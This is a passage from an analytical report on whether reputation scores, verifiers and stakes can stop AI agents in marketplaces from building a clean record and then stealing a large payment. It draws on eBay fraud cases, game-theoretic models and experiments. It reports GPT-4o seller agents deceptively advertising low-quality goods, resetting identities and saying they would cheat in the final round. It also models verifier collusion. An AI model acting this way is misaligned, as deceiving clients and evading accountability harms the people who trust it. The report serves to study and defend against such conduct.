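
In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Luis Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu looked for the same behaviour in the feedback histories of eBay sellers. Of 819 sellers of laptops, collectable coins and Beanie Babies, 152 had stopped trading by January 2004, and another 104 account names were no longer valid. Among the sellers who had left but whose records were still available, an average of 4.38% of the last 25 comments were negative, compared with 1.61% over their whole histories.

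Complaints about one seller rose far more than average before she left. She had 22,755 positive comments, but 11 of her last 25 sales (44%) brought negative ones, compared with 0.6% negative or neutral comments over her whole history. Under the beta formula, those 11 complaints would have lowered her score only from about 0.998 to 0.997.

The average is much less dramatic. A rate of 4.38% is about one complaint in the last 25 sales, so most sellers who left did not cheat their final customers. Some of the increase may also have come from sellers who gave up after illness or a supply problem led to poor service and complaints. But the average could be too low if the missing account names belonged to some of the worst offenders.

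A good record was still useful information on eBay. Sellers with many positive comments were much less likely to leave, and those with more negative comments were more likely to leave amid a burst of complaints. The seller with 22,755 positives was an exception, but a client with a lot of money at stake has to worry about exceptions. Between 22% and 38% of sellers, depending on the product, also started out mostly as buyers and earned their early praise by paying promptly, which was little evidence of how they would behave as sellers.

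Stewart Richardson's case combined several of the forms in the table. *eBay snafu has customers asking where their miniature mice are* (Moses, 2002), an Associated Press report, covered this Michigan dealer in ceramic figurines. Richardson had sold on eBay for several years, had high ratings and ran a physical shop. From 28 December 2001 to 4 January 2002, he auctioned figurines from an apparently fictitious estate. He disappeared on 17 January, and customers posted the first warnings on 22 January, 18 days after the auction ended. The next day, a customer from a different auction praised his packaging.

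Officials estimated that more than 100 people lost about $300,000. One buyer, who had paid nearly $4,000 for six items, told Moses that he hadn't worried about the amount because Richardson seemed to have a good reputation. In 2006 a federal judge sentenced Richardson to six years and two months in prison (GigaLaw, *Man Gets Six Years for Not Delivering eBay Sales*, 2006). Nothing in these reports shows that he planned the fraud when he opened his account. He may have been sincere during his honest years, but buyers in January 2002 would have been just as badly off.

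*Man Arrested In Huge eBay Fraud* (Techdirt, 2003) describes a seller that apparently planned its fraud. Liquidation Universe built up 750 positive reviews over a few months of legitimate sales, then allegedly took more than a million dollars in a few weeks for laptops that did not exist. By the rule of three, 750 clean sales put the failure rate below 0.4%. A separate firm had verified the seller's identity and awarded it a seal. Such a check can help the police find a thief afterwards, but it doesn't show that a seller is honest.

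### What one sold verdict does to a verifier's score

A verifier can exploit a good record in the same ways as an agent. It can judge small jobs accurately and then sell its verdict on a large one, sell many verdicts before any of the faulty work is discovered, or return under a new name. If a verifier rejects all 50 bad submissions in a test, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 6%. As with the agent, this bound applies only to submissions like those in the test, where nobody offered the verifier a bribe.

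Take the selective verifier from the earlier example, which rejected 40 of 50 bad submissions and approved 855 of 950 good ones. Its balanced accuracy was 0.85, with a standard error of 0.029. Now suppose it sells one approval. If it would otherwise have rejected that submission, it catches 39 bad ones instead of 40:

sensitivity = 39/50 = 0.78

balanced accuracy = (0.78 + 0.90)/2 = 0.84

One sold approval lowers the score by 0.01, about a third of its standard error, or not at all if the verifier would have missed the fault anyway. Lowering it by two standard errors would take about six sold approvals, which at $15,000 each could cost clients $90,000. These figures assume that someone later learns the right answer for every submission. If submissions are only occasionally rechecked at random, a single sold approval would probably never affect the score.

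Testing the verifier on more cases makes a single sold verdict harder to detect. With 500 bad and 500 good submissions, the standard error falls to 0.011, but one sold approval lowers balanced accuracy by only 0.001, so its effect relative to the noise is about a quarter of what it was. A larger sample gives a better estimate of the verifier's usual accuracy, but that is of little use to a client whose job receives the sold verdict.

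A dishonest client that has already received good work could also pay the verifier to reject it, so that the client gets a refund. In the original example, one such rejection lowers the verifier's specificity from 855/950 to 854/950 and its balanced accuracy by about 0.0005. The agent that loses its fee would at least have a reason to complain.

### When the agent and its verifier collude

Escrow protects the client from a dishonest agent only if the verifier is honest. When the two collude, the verifier approves a worthless delivery, the escrow program releases the money, and they split it. Collusion is attractive in the short run if each gets more than it would have earned honestly from the job, and it requires no bribe if both have the same owner.

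An agent that steals alone usually gets a failure on its record. Here the marketplace records another success, because it counts the verifier's approval. The agent now has 301 clean jobs and a slightly higher score, and the verifier has one more completed job. Unless the client notices the fault and can have the verdict changed, both look slightly better and can do it again.

Collusion also undermines the reason for paying a verifier. Suppose the client believes that the agent has a 1% chance of delivering bad work and the verifier has a 1% chance of approving it. If the two are independent, the chance of losing the money is one in 10,000, and the expected loss on $15,000 is $1.50. If the verifier approves bad work exactly when this agent delivers it, the chance is 1% and the expected loss is $150. Their separate scores are the same in both cases, so the client could detect the difference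 only by comparing how the verifier treats this agent with how it treats others.

The pair's history may also be suspect. If the same verifier approved most of the agent's 300 jobs, the agent's record and the verifier's record both depend largely on that verifier's word.

### Many agents running one model

A cautious client might split the $15,000 among ten agents, each with 300 clean jobs. If each agent has a 1% chance of failing and they fail independently, the chance of losing everything is one in 10^20. But if all ten run the same model and whatever makes one fail makes them all fail, the chance is one in 100, the same as if the client had hired only one agent. The expected loss is $150 in every case.

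Real agents would lie somewhere in between. A standard formula for correlated risks gives the number of independent agents that would spread the risk equally well:

effective number = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Here *k* is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two of them. With ten agents and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

If the ten agents are identical, their 3,000 clean jobs together show that the model they share rarely fails on $20 jobs. The ten records don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence about how the agents would handle a $15,000 job, because none of them has been tested at that value and all of them would probably respond the same way.

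Agents that run on the same model could also defect together without communicating. If training has left the model with a tendency to take the money when the amount is large enough, every copy has that tendency, even if the agents belong to ten honest, unrelated people. An update to the model could change them all on the same day. Most agent products are built on a handful of model families, so a client who picks the ten agents with the best scores can easily end up with agents that share a model. Differences in instructions, tools and memory would make the agents' behavior less correlated, but how much less would have to be measured.

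Agents with a common owner pose a similar risk even if their models differ, because one person can decide when they all defect. Kerr and Cohen found that sellers could gain a great deal just by offering the same goods through many accounts. When buyers can't tell two unknown sellers apart, each wins half the sales, but if one of them uses nine accounts, it wins 90%. Under the beta system, sellers who did this without cheating anybody earned about three times as much as ordinary honest sellers. An owner with many accounts would also have a large share of the market's open jobs if it later decided to defect.

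### Telling a betrayal from an honest failure

If the client hires the agent with 300 clean jobs and the $15,000 job goes wrong, the agent may have planned a theft. But a job worth 750 times as much as the previous ones is probably also longer, harder and different in kind, so an honest agent might have been unable to do it. In both cases, the record shows 300 successes followed by one expensive failure.

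How suspicious the client should be depends mostly on how often honest agents fail at such work. In the imaginary market above, 5.9% of the agents with clean records were thieves. If honest agents would fail 30% of jobs like this one, the chance that the client has met a thief is

0.059/(0.059 + 0.941 × 0.30) = 17%

If honest agents would fail only 2% of them, it is 76%. A marketplace that treats every large failure as fraud would therefore punish many honest agents for attempting unfamiliar work, and agents would learn to refuse such work.

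The two explanations predict different behaviour on other jobs. An agent that lacks the skill should also fail on small jobs of the new kind, where there is little to steal. An agent that is waiting for a large gain should do well on those jobs but defect even on familiar work once enough money is involved. The agent's 300 jobs were all small and familiar, so its record tests neither prediction. The client could test the first one cheaply by offering a $20 sample of the new work. Passing would rule out some incompetent agents but would not show whether the agent would steal when more money is involved. Testing for that requires putting a large sum at risk.

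An agent's behavior after a failure can also help distinguish an honest failure from a planned betrayal. An agent that reports the problem early, hands over a partial result and returns the unspent money seems more likely to have failed honestly than one that delivers nothing and empties the account. Neither pattern is conclusive, because a thief can submit a plausible but useless attempt, and an honest agent may have spent the money on computing before it discovered that it couldn't finish.

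## When waiting and then defecting pays

The agent with 300 clean jobs earns $2 on each $20 job. Suppose that no client would ever hire it again after a theft. By stealing, it gives up $2 on every job it would otherwise have done. Later jobs count for less than the next one, because the owner prefers money sooner and because the business may end before they arrive. The discount factor, β, is the value today of a dollar due one job from now. If the agent makes a profit of *m* per job, the income that a thief gives up is worth

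β*m* + β²*m* + β³*m* + … = β*m*/(1 − β)

Honesty pays if the one-shot gain is no larger than this sum. (Strictly, the gain to compare is what the theft adds to the honest profit on the same job.)

With *m* = $2 and β = 0.99, the agent's reputation is worth $198. That is enough to deter cheating on a $20 job, where keeping the payment without doing the work gains the agent only $18 more than doing it. It is far too little to deter the agent from stealing the new client's $15,000, since even if the agent could earn $1,500 honestly on that job, theft would gain it another $13,500.

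The result depends heavily on β. The factor β/(1 − β) is the number of future jobs the agent expects, after discounting, which is 99 here. At $2 a job, the agent would need 6,750 of them to outweigh $13,500, or almost two years of uninterrupted business at ten jobs a day. The size of future jobs matters too. If the $15,000 job were the first in a long series of the same size, each with a profit of $1,500, the agent's reputation would be worth $148,500 and it would lose money by stealing. The client is at risk because this job is far larger than any the agent expects later.

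The same calculation applies to a verifier. If it earns $2 per verdict and has the same β, any bribe above $198 is worth more to it than keeping its reputation. An agent that stands to gain $15,000 from a false approval can easily pay that much.

### When both sides know which job is the last

The formula assumes that another job is always likely. If everyone instead knows that the market will close after job 300, the agent has no future income to protect on that job, so it will steal, and a client who understands this won't hire it. Honesty on job 299 then can't earn the agent another job, so it will steal on that job too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier job, back to the first. Economists call this backward induction, and it implies that reputation gives no protection at any point.

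People in experiments tend to cooperate for a while even when they know how long the game lasts. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a small doubt about the other player's character is enough to make this cooperation rational.

In each round of their game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *a* (more than 1) and the victim gets *b* (less than 0). One player believes there is a small probability *d* that the other can only play tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move.

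If the other player is in fact rational and defects first, it gives itself away, because tit-for-tat would never do that. From then on both players defect and earn nothing. By imitating tit-for-tat, the rational player keeps the cooperation going at little cost. Kreps and colleagues prove that it will do so whenever the number of rounds left is more than

(2*a* − 4*b* + 2*d*)/*d*

With *a* = 1.5, *b* = −1 and a 10% doubt, that is 72 rounds. The formula doesn't include the total length of the game, so cooperation lasts at least until about 72 rounds remain, whether the game has 100 rounds or 10,000. This excludes equilibria that both players could improve on. Cooperation may last much longer, since Kreps and colleagues call their bounds loose and give an example in which defection should come only in the final round.

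The rational player's record looks like delayed defection, with a long clean run and a betrayal near the end. In a variation of the model, the partner knows that it faces an opportunist, but the opportunist isn't sure that the partner knows. Cooperation still lasts until near the end, because the partner earns more by acting as if it were deceived. Similarly, a client could sensibly hire an agent that it expects to steal eventually, provided that the theft is far enough in the future.

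Andreoni and Miller tested this model directly in experiments in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and concluded that it seems to predict behaviour well.

Backward induction also requires both sides to know exactly when the interaction will end, and to know that the other side knows. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a very small departure from this shared knowledge makes cooperation possible. That is reassuring for markets with no fixed closing date, but it doesn't help when only an agent's owner knows the date. If the owner has decided to shut the agent down on Friday, the agent has almost no reason left to protect its reputation, while its clients still see an ordinary agent with a good record.

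### When the record misses some betrayals

The $198 also rests on the assumption that clients learn of every theft and never punish an honest agent by mistake. Aperjis, Miao and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Variable Temptations and Black Mark Reputations*, drop both assumptions. In their model, clients see only how many betrayals an agent has on its record, which the paper calls black marks, and stop trusting the agent once it reaches some cutoff. The size of the temptation varies at random from one deal to the next, and clients never see it. A betrayal escapes the record with probability *r*, and honest service earns a black mark with probability *q*. The agent resists a temptation as long as it is no larger than

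β × (1 − *r* − *q*) × (value of the current record − value of a record with one more mark)

With a perfect record, a cutoff of one mark and no larger temptations to come, this becomes β*m*/(1 − β) again.

If a verifier decides which jobs count as failures, then *r* is 1 minus its sensitivity and *q* is 1 minus its specificity. The factor (1 − *r* − *q*) is therefore the verifier's J, which is 0.70 for the selective verifier (sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.90).

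The damage to the agent's incentives is much greater than a factor of 0.70 suggests. Under a one-mark rule, an honest agent now has a 10% chance on every job of losing its business through a wrongful rejection. A clean record is worth $200 if verdicts are perfect (the $2 from the current job plus $198), but only $2/(1 − 0.99 × 0.90) = $18.35 with this verifier. The largest temptation that the agent would resist is

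0.99 × 0.70 × $18.35 = $12.72

That is less than the $18 it could gain by stealing the payment for an ordinary $20 job. An agent that would be honest if verdicts were perfect now has a reason to steal from everyone.

Missed betrayals weaken the deterrent even if no honest verifier is ever punished. Suppose a marketplace rechecks 5% of a verifier's verdicts, makes no mistakes in those checks, and expels the verifier if it catches a single sold approval. The deterrent is then 0.99 × 0.05 × $200, or $9.90.

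Giving agents a second chance protects the honest ones but makes the first betrayal more tempting. If clients stop trusting an agent only at its second mark, a clean record is worth about $35 to an honest agent instead of $18. But the largest temptation that an agent with a clean record would resist falls to $11.55, while an agent with one mark would resist up to $12.72. Aperjis and colleagues prove more generally that, in their model, an agent with more marks is less likely to betray the next client. An agent far from the cutoff loses less from another mark than an agent close to it. Aperjis and colleagues also mention EachNet, a Chinese auction site where sellers had to leave after three warnings.

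It would be risky to conclude that clients should prefer agents with bad records, because the model's agents are identical except for the temptations they happen to meet. In a real market, dishonest agents collect bad marks faster, so a bad mark is also evidence of dishonesty. Aperjis and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Cabral and Hortaçsu's finding that, after a first negative rating, eBay sellers tend to get a second in less time than the first took.

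Aperjis and colleagues prove that showing clients how many jobs an agent has completed doesn't raise the maximum number of marks they can tolerate. The number therefore adds nothing to discipline here, although it is useful for selection. In one of their examples, β is 0.98, recording is perfect, and temptations are spread evenly between zero and 30 times the honest profit. Clients must then stop trusting an agent at its tenth betrayal at the latest, however many jobs it has completed. If they were more lenient, exclusion would be so far away that the agent would betray them more than half the time, and they would do better not to trust it at all.

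### How a long record wears out

Noisy verdicts also affect how long a reputation can last. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, study one long-lived agent that serves a succession of clients. Each client sees earlier results, which are only imperfect evidence of how the agent behaved. The agent is either committed to good service or a normal profit-seeker that would give poor service in a one-off deal.

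Earlier theory showed that a patient profit-seeker can earn nearly as much as if it were committed to good service. Cripps and colleagues prove that this benefit is temporary, because clients almost surely learn eventually that they are dealing with a profit-seeker.

If the profit-seeker always gave good service, it would produce the same mixture of good and bad results as the committed type. Clients could not use a bad result to tell the two apart, so they would ignore it, and the profit-seeker would then have no reason to give good service. It must therefore give poor service some of the time, and over a long enough record clients learn what it is from the extra bad results.

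Clients who are almost certain that an agent is honest barely react to one more bad result, so each lapse does the agent almost no harm. Simple scores have the same weakness. Under the beta formula, a failure after 3,000 clean jobs lowers the score a tenth as much as one after 300.

This result is about agents that cut corners. If clients can see exactly what an agent did, a single lapse exposes it, and a reputation can last forever. Clients could see an open theft of $15,000 almost that clearly.

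Cripps and colleagues conclude that reputations can have a lasting effect only if something keeps renewing clients' uncertainty about whom they are dealing with. A change in an AI agent's model or owner would renew that uncertainty. Clients who know that these changes happen have a reason to keep reacting to new failures, which gives an honest agent a continuing reason to avoid failing.

### What a new name does to the deterrent

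So far, we have assumed that a caught thief loses all its future income. If it can return under a new name, it loses only the income it misses during the "dues-paying" period that Friedman and Resnick described.

Suppose a new identity has to do *n* jobs at no profit before clients pay it the normal rate. In the running example, a theft that destroys the old identity costs the agent

$198 × (1 − 0.99^*n*)

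If newcomers must do 50 such jobs, the deterrent is $78. If they must do only ten, it is $19, barely more than the $18 gain from stealing the payment for a $20 job.

The same formula gives the cost of a suspension of *n* jobs for an agent that keeps its name, and no suspension can cost the agent more than $198. Aperjis and colleagues point out that clients can enforce a suspension only if the record has enough information about timing. A count of betrayals alone doesn't show whether an agent has already served its suspension.

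### A model in which reputation attracts more money

In the calculations above, the agent's usual business stays the same however good its reputation becomes. *Tempting the Agent*, the model by Gatta and colleagues, drops this assumption. It describes an agent by its score level, *F*, and the depth of its record, *M*, both between 0 and 1. These determine *v*(*F*, *M*), the amount of client money the agent handles in one period.

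The volume rises with both *F* and *M* and is zero if either is zero. A high score attracts more business when a deep record supports it. In the numerical examples, *v* is the square root of *F* × *M*. An agent with a score of 0.9 and a record depth of 0.04 handles a volume of 0.19, while one with the same score and a depth of 0.9 handles 0.9.

In each period the agent either works honestly or steals. If it works honestly, it earns a fee *f* on the volume and chooses how much effort to put in. More effort costs more but earns better feedback, which raises its score. If it steals, it takes a share θ of the volume, pays a re-entry cost *R* and, in the main version of the model, restarts with a low score and a thin record. In the baseline, the fee is 6%, the stealable share is 70%, the re-entry cost is 0.05 and the agent restarts at *F* = *M* = 0.01.

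The temptation function, Δ, is the value of stealing now minus the value of staying honest now, including everything the agent can expect to earn afterwards. Without a stake it is

Δ = (θ − *f*)*v* − *R* + β*V*(restart) − [β*V*(next honest position) − cost of effort]

*V* is the most the agent can earn from a given position onwards. The agent chooses the effort that maximizes the bracketed expression, and it steals if Δ is positive.

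A better reputation raises both *v*, which adds to temptation, and the value of the next honest position, which reduces it.

### When a better record makes theft more tempting

Gatta and colleagues get a clear answer for reputations that change very slowly. In the limit where one period leaves the record unchanged, an honest agent earns *fv* in every period for ever, which is worth *fv*/(1 − β). It also makes no effort in this limit, because effort couldn't improve its score. A thief takes θ*v* once and then has the value of a fresh start, which is the same whatever its reputation was. An extra dollar of volume therefore adds θ to the value of theft and *f*/(1 − β) to the value of honesty. Temptation rises with reputation when the first is larger, or

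θ(1 − β) > *f*

With θ = 0.7 and *f* = 0.06, the switch comes at β = 1 − 0.06/0.7 = 0.914. At β = 0.90, an extra dollar of volume adds $0.70 to the payoff from theft and $0.60 to the payoff from honesty, so a better reputation makes theft more tempting. At β = 0.95, the payoff from honesty rises by $1.20 instead, which makes theft less tempting as reputation improves.

This condition shows only the direction in which temptation moves. Whether the agent actually steals also depends on the cost of starting again. At β = 0.90, with the baseline re-entry cost and restart position, honesty is worth 0.60*v* and theft is worth about 0.70*v* − 0.045:

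| Volume | Honesty | Theft | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.120 | 0.095 | Honesty |
| 0.45 | 0.270 | 0.270 | About equal |
| 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.655 | Theft |

An agent with a score of 0.9 reaches the volume of 0.45 at a record depth of about 0.22. It works honestly below that depth and steals above it, even though its character and patience are the same, because a deeper record attracts more money. In such a market, a client who insists on a high score and a long record would pick the agents for whom theft is profitable.

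The agent with 300 clean jobs isn't in that position. Its fee is 10% of each job, it could steal the whole payment, and its β is 0.99, so θ(1 − β) is 0.01, well below the fee of 0.10. More business of the usual kind would make it less inclined to steal. The threat to the new client comes from one job 750 times the usual size. The model can't represent such a jump, because it treats volume as a smooth function of reputation alone.

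Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model by computer to see how slow the updates must be for the formula to hold. When the score and the record depth moved 0.1% of the way towards the latest information in each period, the line between honesty and theft almost matched the formula. As updates sped up, to as much as 20% per period, the line moved away from the formula, and temptation no longer always rose with reputation. The forgetting factor of 0.98 used earlier in this report corresponds to an update of about 2% per job, so the formula is only a rough guide to such a score.

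### How large a stake would have to be

A stake lowers the payoff from both stealing and staying honest. Let *k* be the agent's stake as a share of its volume. An agent that steals forfeits the stake, while an honest agent keeps it but can't use the money elsewhere. This costs the honest agent *a* per dollar staked in every period, which Gatta and colleagues call the opportunity cost.

With β = 0.90, *a* = 0.03 and slow updates, the two values become

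honesty = (0.60 − 0.30*k*)*v*

theft ≈ (0.70 − *k*)*v* − 0.045

Three different thresholds follow from the model:

| What the stake achieves | Stake as a share of volume |
|---|---|
| No agent does better by stealing | about 8% |
| Temptation stops rising with reputation | about 14% |
| Theft brings no immediate gain at any reputation | about 61% |

The 8% comes from setting the values of honesty and theft equal for an agent with the maximum volume of 1, where theft is most attractive. At 14%, an extra dollar of volume adds the same amount to both values, because 0.70 − *k* equals 0.60 − 0.30*k*. Between 8% and 14%, a better reputation still makes theft more attractive relative to honesty, but honesty is worth more at every volume.

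A 14% stake does not by itself make theft unprofitable. If re-entry were free, that stake would keep the temptation to steal constant as reputation rises, but theft would still be slightly profitable at every reputation because a thief could start again and steal again.

The 61% figure ignores the future altogether. It compares what an agent with the maximum volume can take today, after forfeiting its stake and paying the re-entry cost, with the fee it would earn today:

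(0.70 − 0.06 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.03) = 0.61

An agent with valuable future business to lose needs a smaller stake to stay honest. But the lower figures assume that the agent values its future at β = 0.90, and an agent about to leave the market values it at zero. A departing agent also wouldn't pay the re-entry cost, so its threshold is 0.64/0.97, or 66%. A marketplace that wants to be safe against departing agents therefore needs a stake about eight times the size of the one it needs when it relies on agents wanting to stay. The calculation also leaves out the effort that a thief saves.

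### When a stake makes honesty more expensive

A larger stake can also increase temptation. The honest agent in this model never withdraws its stake, so it bears the opportunity cost indefinitely. The present value of that cost is *a*/(1 − β) per dollar staked. At *a* = 0.03 and β = 0.90 it is $0.30, much less than the dollar that a thief forfeits. At *a* = 0.075 and β = 0.95 it is $1.50. Keeping the dollar locked up is then worse for the agent than losing it, so a larger stake makes theft more tempting for high-volume agents.

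Raising the stake makes temptation rise less steeply with reputation when *a* is below 1 − β and more steeply when *a* is above it. The computer solutions showed the same pattern at β = 0.95, where the dividing line is 0.05. A higher stake made temptation rise less steeply when *a* was 0.025 and more steeply when it was 0.075.

Gatta and colleagues prove that in the slow-update limit this effect never leads an honest agent to steal, as long as *a* is smaller than the fee rate. They leave open what happens when the opportunity cost is larger. To keep it down, they suggest paying interest on stakes or accepting assets with few other uses.

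Stakes can also reduce the quality of honest work. Gatta and colleagues prove that, for agents that never steal, the most profitable level of effort never rises, and may fall, as the stake increases. Effort pays off by raising the agent's score, which attracts more volume, but the opportunity cost of the stake reduces the profit on that volume. At *a* = 0.03, a 14% stake lowers the net fee from 6% to about 5.6% of volume, and a 61% stake lowers it to about 4.2%. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that still prevents theft.

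An agent's effort also depends on its reputation. Effort stays the same or falls as the score rises, because a further improvement attracts less extra business when the score is already high. A deeper record never reduces effort, because a good score attracts more business when there is more evidence behind it. An agent may therefore have more reason to work hard than another with the same score but a shallower record.

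### Why keeping the old name can be worse

All the slow-update results assume that a thief has to start again under a new name. Gatta and colleagues prove that theft is at least as attractive if the thief can keep its old name, provided that what remains of its record is better than a fresh start.

If a theft moves a thief's score 2% of the way towards zero, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.882, and the thief keeps the depth of its record. A new identity would start at 0.01 for both score and depth. When scores change this slowly, a thief that keeps its name loses almost no reputation and can steal again in the next period.

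The proof assumes that the value of future business is the same in both markets, although it would really differ. In the computer solutions, which account for this difference, theft still generally pays at fewer combinations of score and depth when the thief has to restart.

### What the model leaves out

*Tempting the Agent* presents a theoretical model with illustrative numbers. Gatta and colleagues did not estimate the fee, the stealable share or β from any real market, so the model can't show which side of 0.914 a particular agent is on.

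In the model, a given level of effort always produces the same feedback, so an honest agent never suffers from a mistaken verdict, although such verdicts greatly affected the black-mark calculation.

Nobody in the model rates strategically. Owners can't buy praise, competitors can't post false complaints, and every theft damages the thief's record or forces it to restart. An agent that colluded with its verifier would avoid that penalty. Gatta and colleagues leave random feedback, strategic evaluators and tests against market data to future work.

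## How language-model agents behave in markets run on reputation

The calculations in the last section describe an agent that compares its future income with the gain from cheating and takes whichever is larger. A language model might make that comparison badly or not at all, so researchers have put language-model agents into simulated markets and recorded how often they cheat.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* starts from Kerr and Cohen's catalogue of cheating strategies. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues built a market called TruthMarketTwin, in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, played every buyer and seller.

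### Ten sellers, ten buyers and ten rounds

Each run had ten sellers, ten buyers and ten rounds, and the researchers did five runs under each set of rules. In every round, each seller received $18 to spend on production. It chose what quality to make and what quality to advertise, and the price depended on the advertised quality.

| | High quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to produce | $4 | $2 |
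| Price | $8 | $3 |
| Value to the buyer | $12 | $4 |

An honest seller made $4 on a high-quality product and $1 on a low-quality one. A seller that passed off a low-quality product as high-quality made $6, and the buyer lost $4.

Buyers saw the advertised quality, the price and the seller's count of good and bad ratings. They learned the true quality only after paying, and then rated the seller. Their ratings became public after a delay, whose length the paper doesn't give. From a certain round on, a seller could wipe its ratings and start again.

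A second version of the market added warrants. A warrant is a stake on a single claim, here $8 for a claim of high quality. A buyer who received low quality could challenge the claim for $1 and collect the $8. The seller's profit on a deceptive sale was therefore

without a forfeited warrant: 8 − 2 = $6

with a forfeited warrant: 8 − 2 − 8 = −$2

If buyers challenge with probability *p*, a deceptive sale under a warrant earns an average of 6 − 8*p* dollars. Lei and colleagues note that this is less than the $4 from an honest sale once *p* is above 1/4. But a seller's $18 budget buys either nine low-quality products or four high-quality ones. If the warrant money doesn't come out of that budget, a seller that spends it all on low-quality products and sells them deceptively earns an average of 54 − 72*p* dollars in total, compared with $16 for an honest seller. Buyers would then have to challenge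 more than half the time for honesty to earn more.

### What the sellers said they would do

In the market with ratings only, the researchers asked every seller five questions each round. They kept the questions out of the sellers' memory so that asking them wouldn't change later behaviour. Each question described a weakness of reputation systems and offered two answers, one of which exploited it.

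| Weakness | The exploiting answer | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving at the end | Sell low quality in the final round | 100% |
| Re-entry | Reset the identity after many bad reviews | 63.4% |
| Initial window | Sell low quality while buyers have no history to go on | 43.4% |
| Value imbalance | Cut prices to build a high score quickly | 23.2% |
| Rating lag | Cheat before the bad ratings appear | 16.2% |

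Lei and colleagues conclude that the agents exploit these weaknesses autonomously, without explicit instruction. The answers don't fully support that conclusion, because each question described a strategy and listed it as the first option, so the sellers didn't have to think of one. A habit of picking the first option can't explain everything, though, since only 16.2% picked it for rating lag. The sellers' standing instructions also gave them a single objective, to maximise total profit.

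Some of the questions also measure something other than dishonesty. The re-entry question told every seller that it had many bad reviews because of past fraud, even if it had never cheated. The value-imbalance question comes closest to delayed defection, because it mentioned that the seller could "potentially" use the high score later. But a seller could also have said yes only to attract customers with an introductory discount, and no seller in this market could change its prices.

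### What the sellers did

In the runs with the questions, 26% of the products listed were low quality but advertised as high quality. Sellers reset their identities 10.6 times per run, or about once per seller. The researchers then compared the two sets of rules in what appear to be separate runs. They also tested three messages about financial trouble, posted to sellers at the start of a run. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result for ratings only, then for ratings with warrants.

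| Message to sellers | Deceptive sales per run | Sellers' profit | Buyers' net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 / 14.0 | $1,234 / $1,625 | $776 / $1,485 |
| Platform fees have risen | 7.4 / 0.0 | $1,506 / $1,584 | $1,432 / $1,584 |
| Competitors have cut prices | 9.8 / 8.0 | $1,449 / $1,530 | $1,351 / $1,450 |
| A loan payment is due | 9.6 / 1.0 | $1,543 / $1,575 | $1,447 / $1,565 |

Without a message, warrants reduced deception from 13% of sales to 3%, and the combined gain of buyers and sellers rose by 55%. Sellers did better mainly because they produced more. Judging by the quantities they made, they spent about 64% of their production budget when the market had only ratings and 92% when it had warrants.

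The sellers knew when the market would end, because their instructions gave the number of rounds and each round's message gave the current round. If all ten had acted on what they said about a final round and put their whole budgets into low quality, they would have made 90 low-quality products in round ten. In the comparison runs, they made 48 in the first round and only 10 to 13 in each later round, including the last, although their written reasoning turned to deception more often in rounds eight to ten. The 100% figure is therefore a poor guide to how these sellers behaved, but sellers in the runs with the questions cheated more and may have followed a different pattern.

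Cheating in every round would have been the most profitable strategy. Buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer at fixed prices, so a bad rating didn't reduce a seller's sales. Ten sellers that always cheated would have made $5,400 per run, and ten honest sellers that made only high-quality products would have made $1,600. The actual sellers made $1,234, less than either strategy would have earned. They may have been reacting sensibly to what they knew, because their instructions warned that some products might not sell and that better ratings might attract buyers. The experiment therefore shows how often GPT-4o cheats when it has reason to think ratings matter, but not whether it would cheat less if ratings really affected sales.

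### Why warrants reduced deception

The totals suggest that no seller ever lost a warrant. Per run, the sellers in the warrant market sold an average of 364.6 honest high-quality products, 83 honest low-quality ones and 14 deceptive ones. With no penalties at all, their profit would be

364.6 × $4 + 83 × $1 + 14 × $6 = $1,625.40

Lei and colleagues report exactly this profit, and the buyers' total also matches to the cent. Either nobody won a challenge in any of the five runs, or the totals leave out the penalties.

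The fall in deception is hard to explain by incentives alone. A penalty can deter sellers even if no one pays it, but sellers in this market could avoid the risk by cheating without a warrant, since buyers bought those products too. Sellers may have expected buyers to avoid products without warrants, or reading the rules may itself have influenced them, since the warrant version of the instructions explained at length what happens to honest and misleading claims. Lei and colleagues found that sellers with warrants reasoned more about quality and truthful marketing, and interpret this as a change in how the agents think. The extra text in the instructions could have produced the same shift in vocabulary.

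The size of the effect is also uncertain. With ratings only, sellers listed 131.6 deceptive products per run when the researchers were asking questions, but listed and sold 45.8 in the comparison runs. The paper doesn't explain this gap, which is larger than the drop from 45.8 to 14.0 that it attributes to warrants.

Sellers who read a message saying they were in financial trouble cheated far less than sellers who read no message, even without warrants. The messages didn't change any price or cost in the market, so they tested the effect of reading about pressure more than the effect of being under it. Sellers in those runs could also talk to one another, but sellers in the runs without a message apparently could not, though the paper contradicts itself on this. Profit margins stayed the same in the price war, although Lei and colleagues suggest that warrants did little there because margins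 were squeezed. With five runs, the difference between 9.8 and 8.0 could easily be due to chance.

### Language-model sellers and human buyers

Mehta, Nichols and colleagues had already tested staked claims in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (2025), with 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of product sales. As Lei and colleagues describe the experiment, language models sold to human buyers. The models advertised deceptively when ratings were the only restraint, and warrants reduced the deception while raising honest sellers' profits. The result is somewhat reassuring because the buyers were real people, but Mehta is also an author of the TruthMarketTwin paper, so the two studies are not independent.

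A working paper from the same team, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), also had 250 participants and may report the same experiment, although it calls its sellers "adaptive bot sellers". Each person played up to seven rounds, and sellers could switch to a new brand for free after each round. A seller caught cheating under a warrant still made $2 on the sale, compared with $6 for an honest seller with a warrant.

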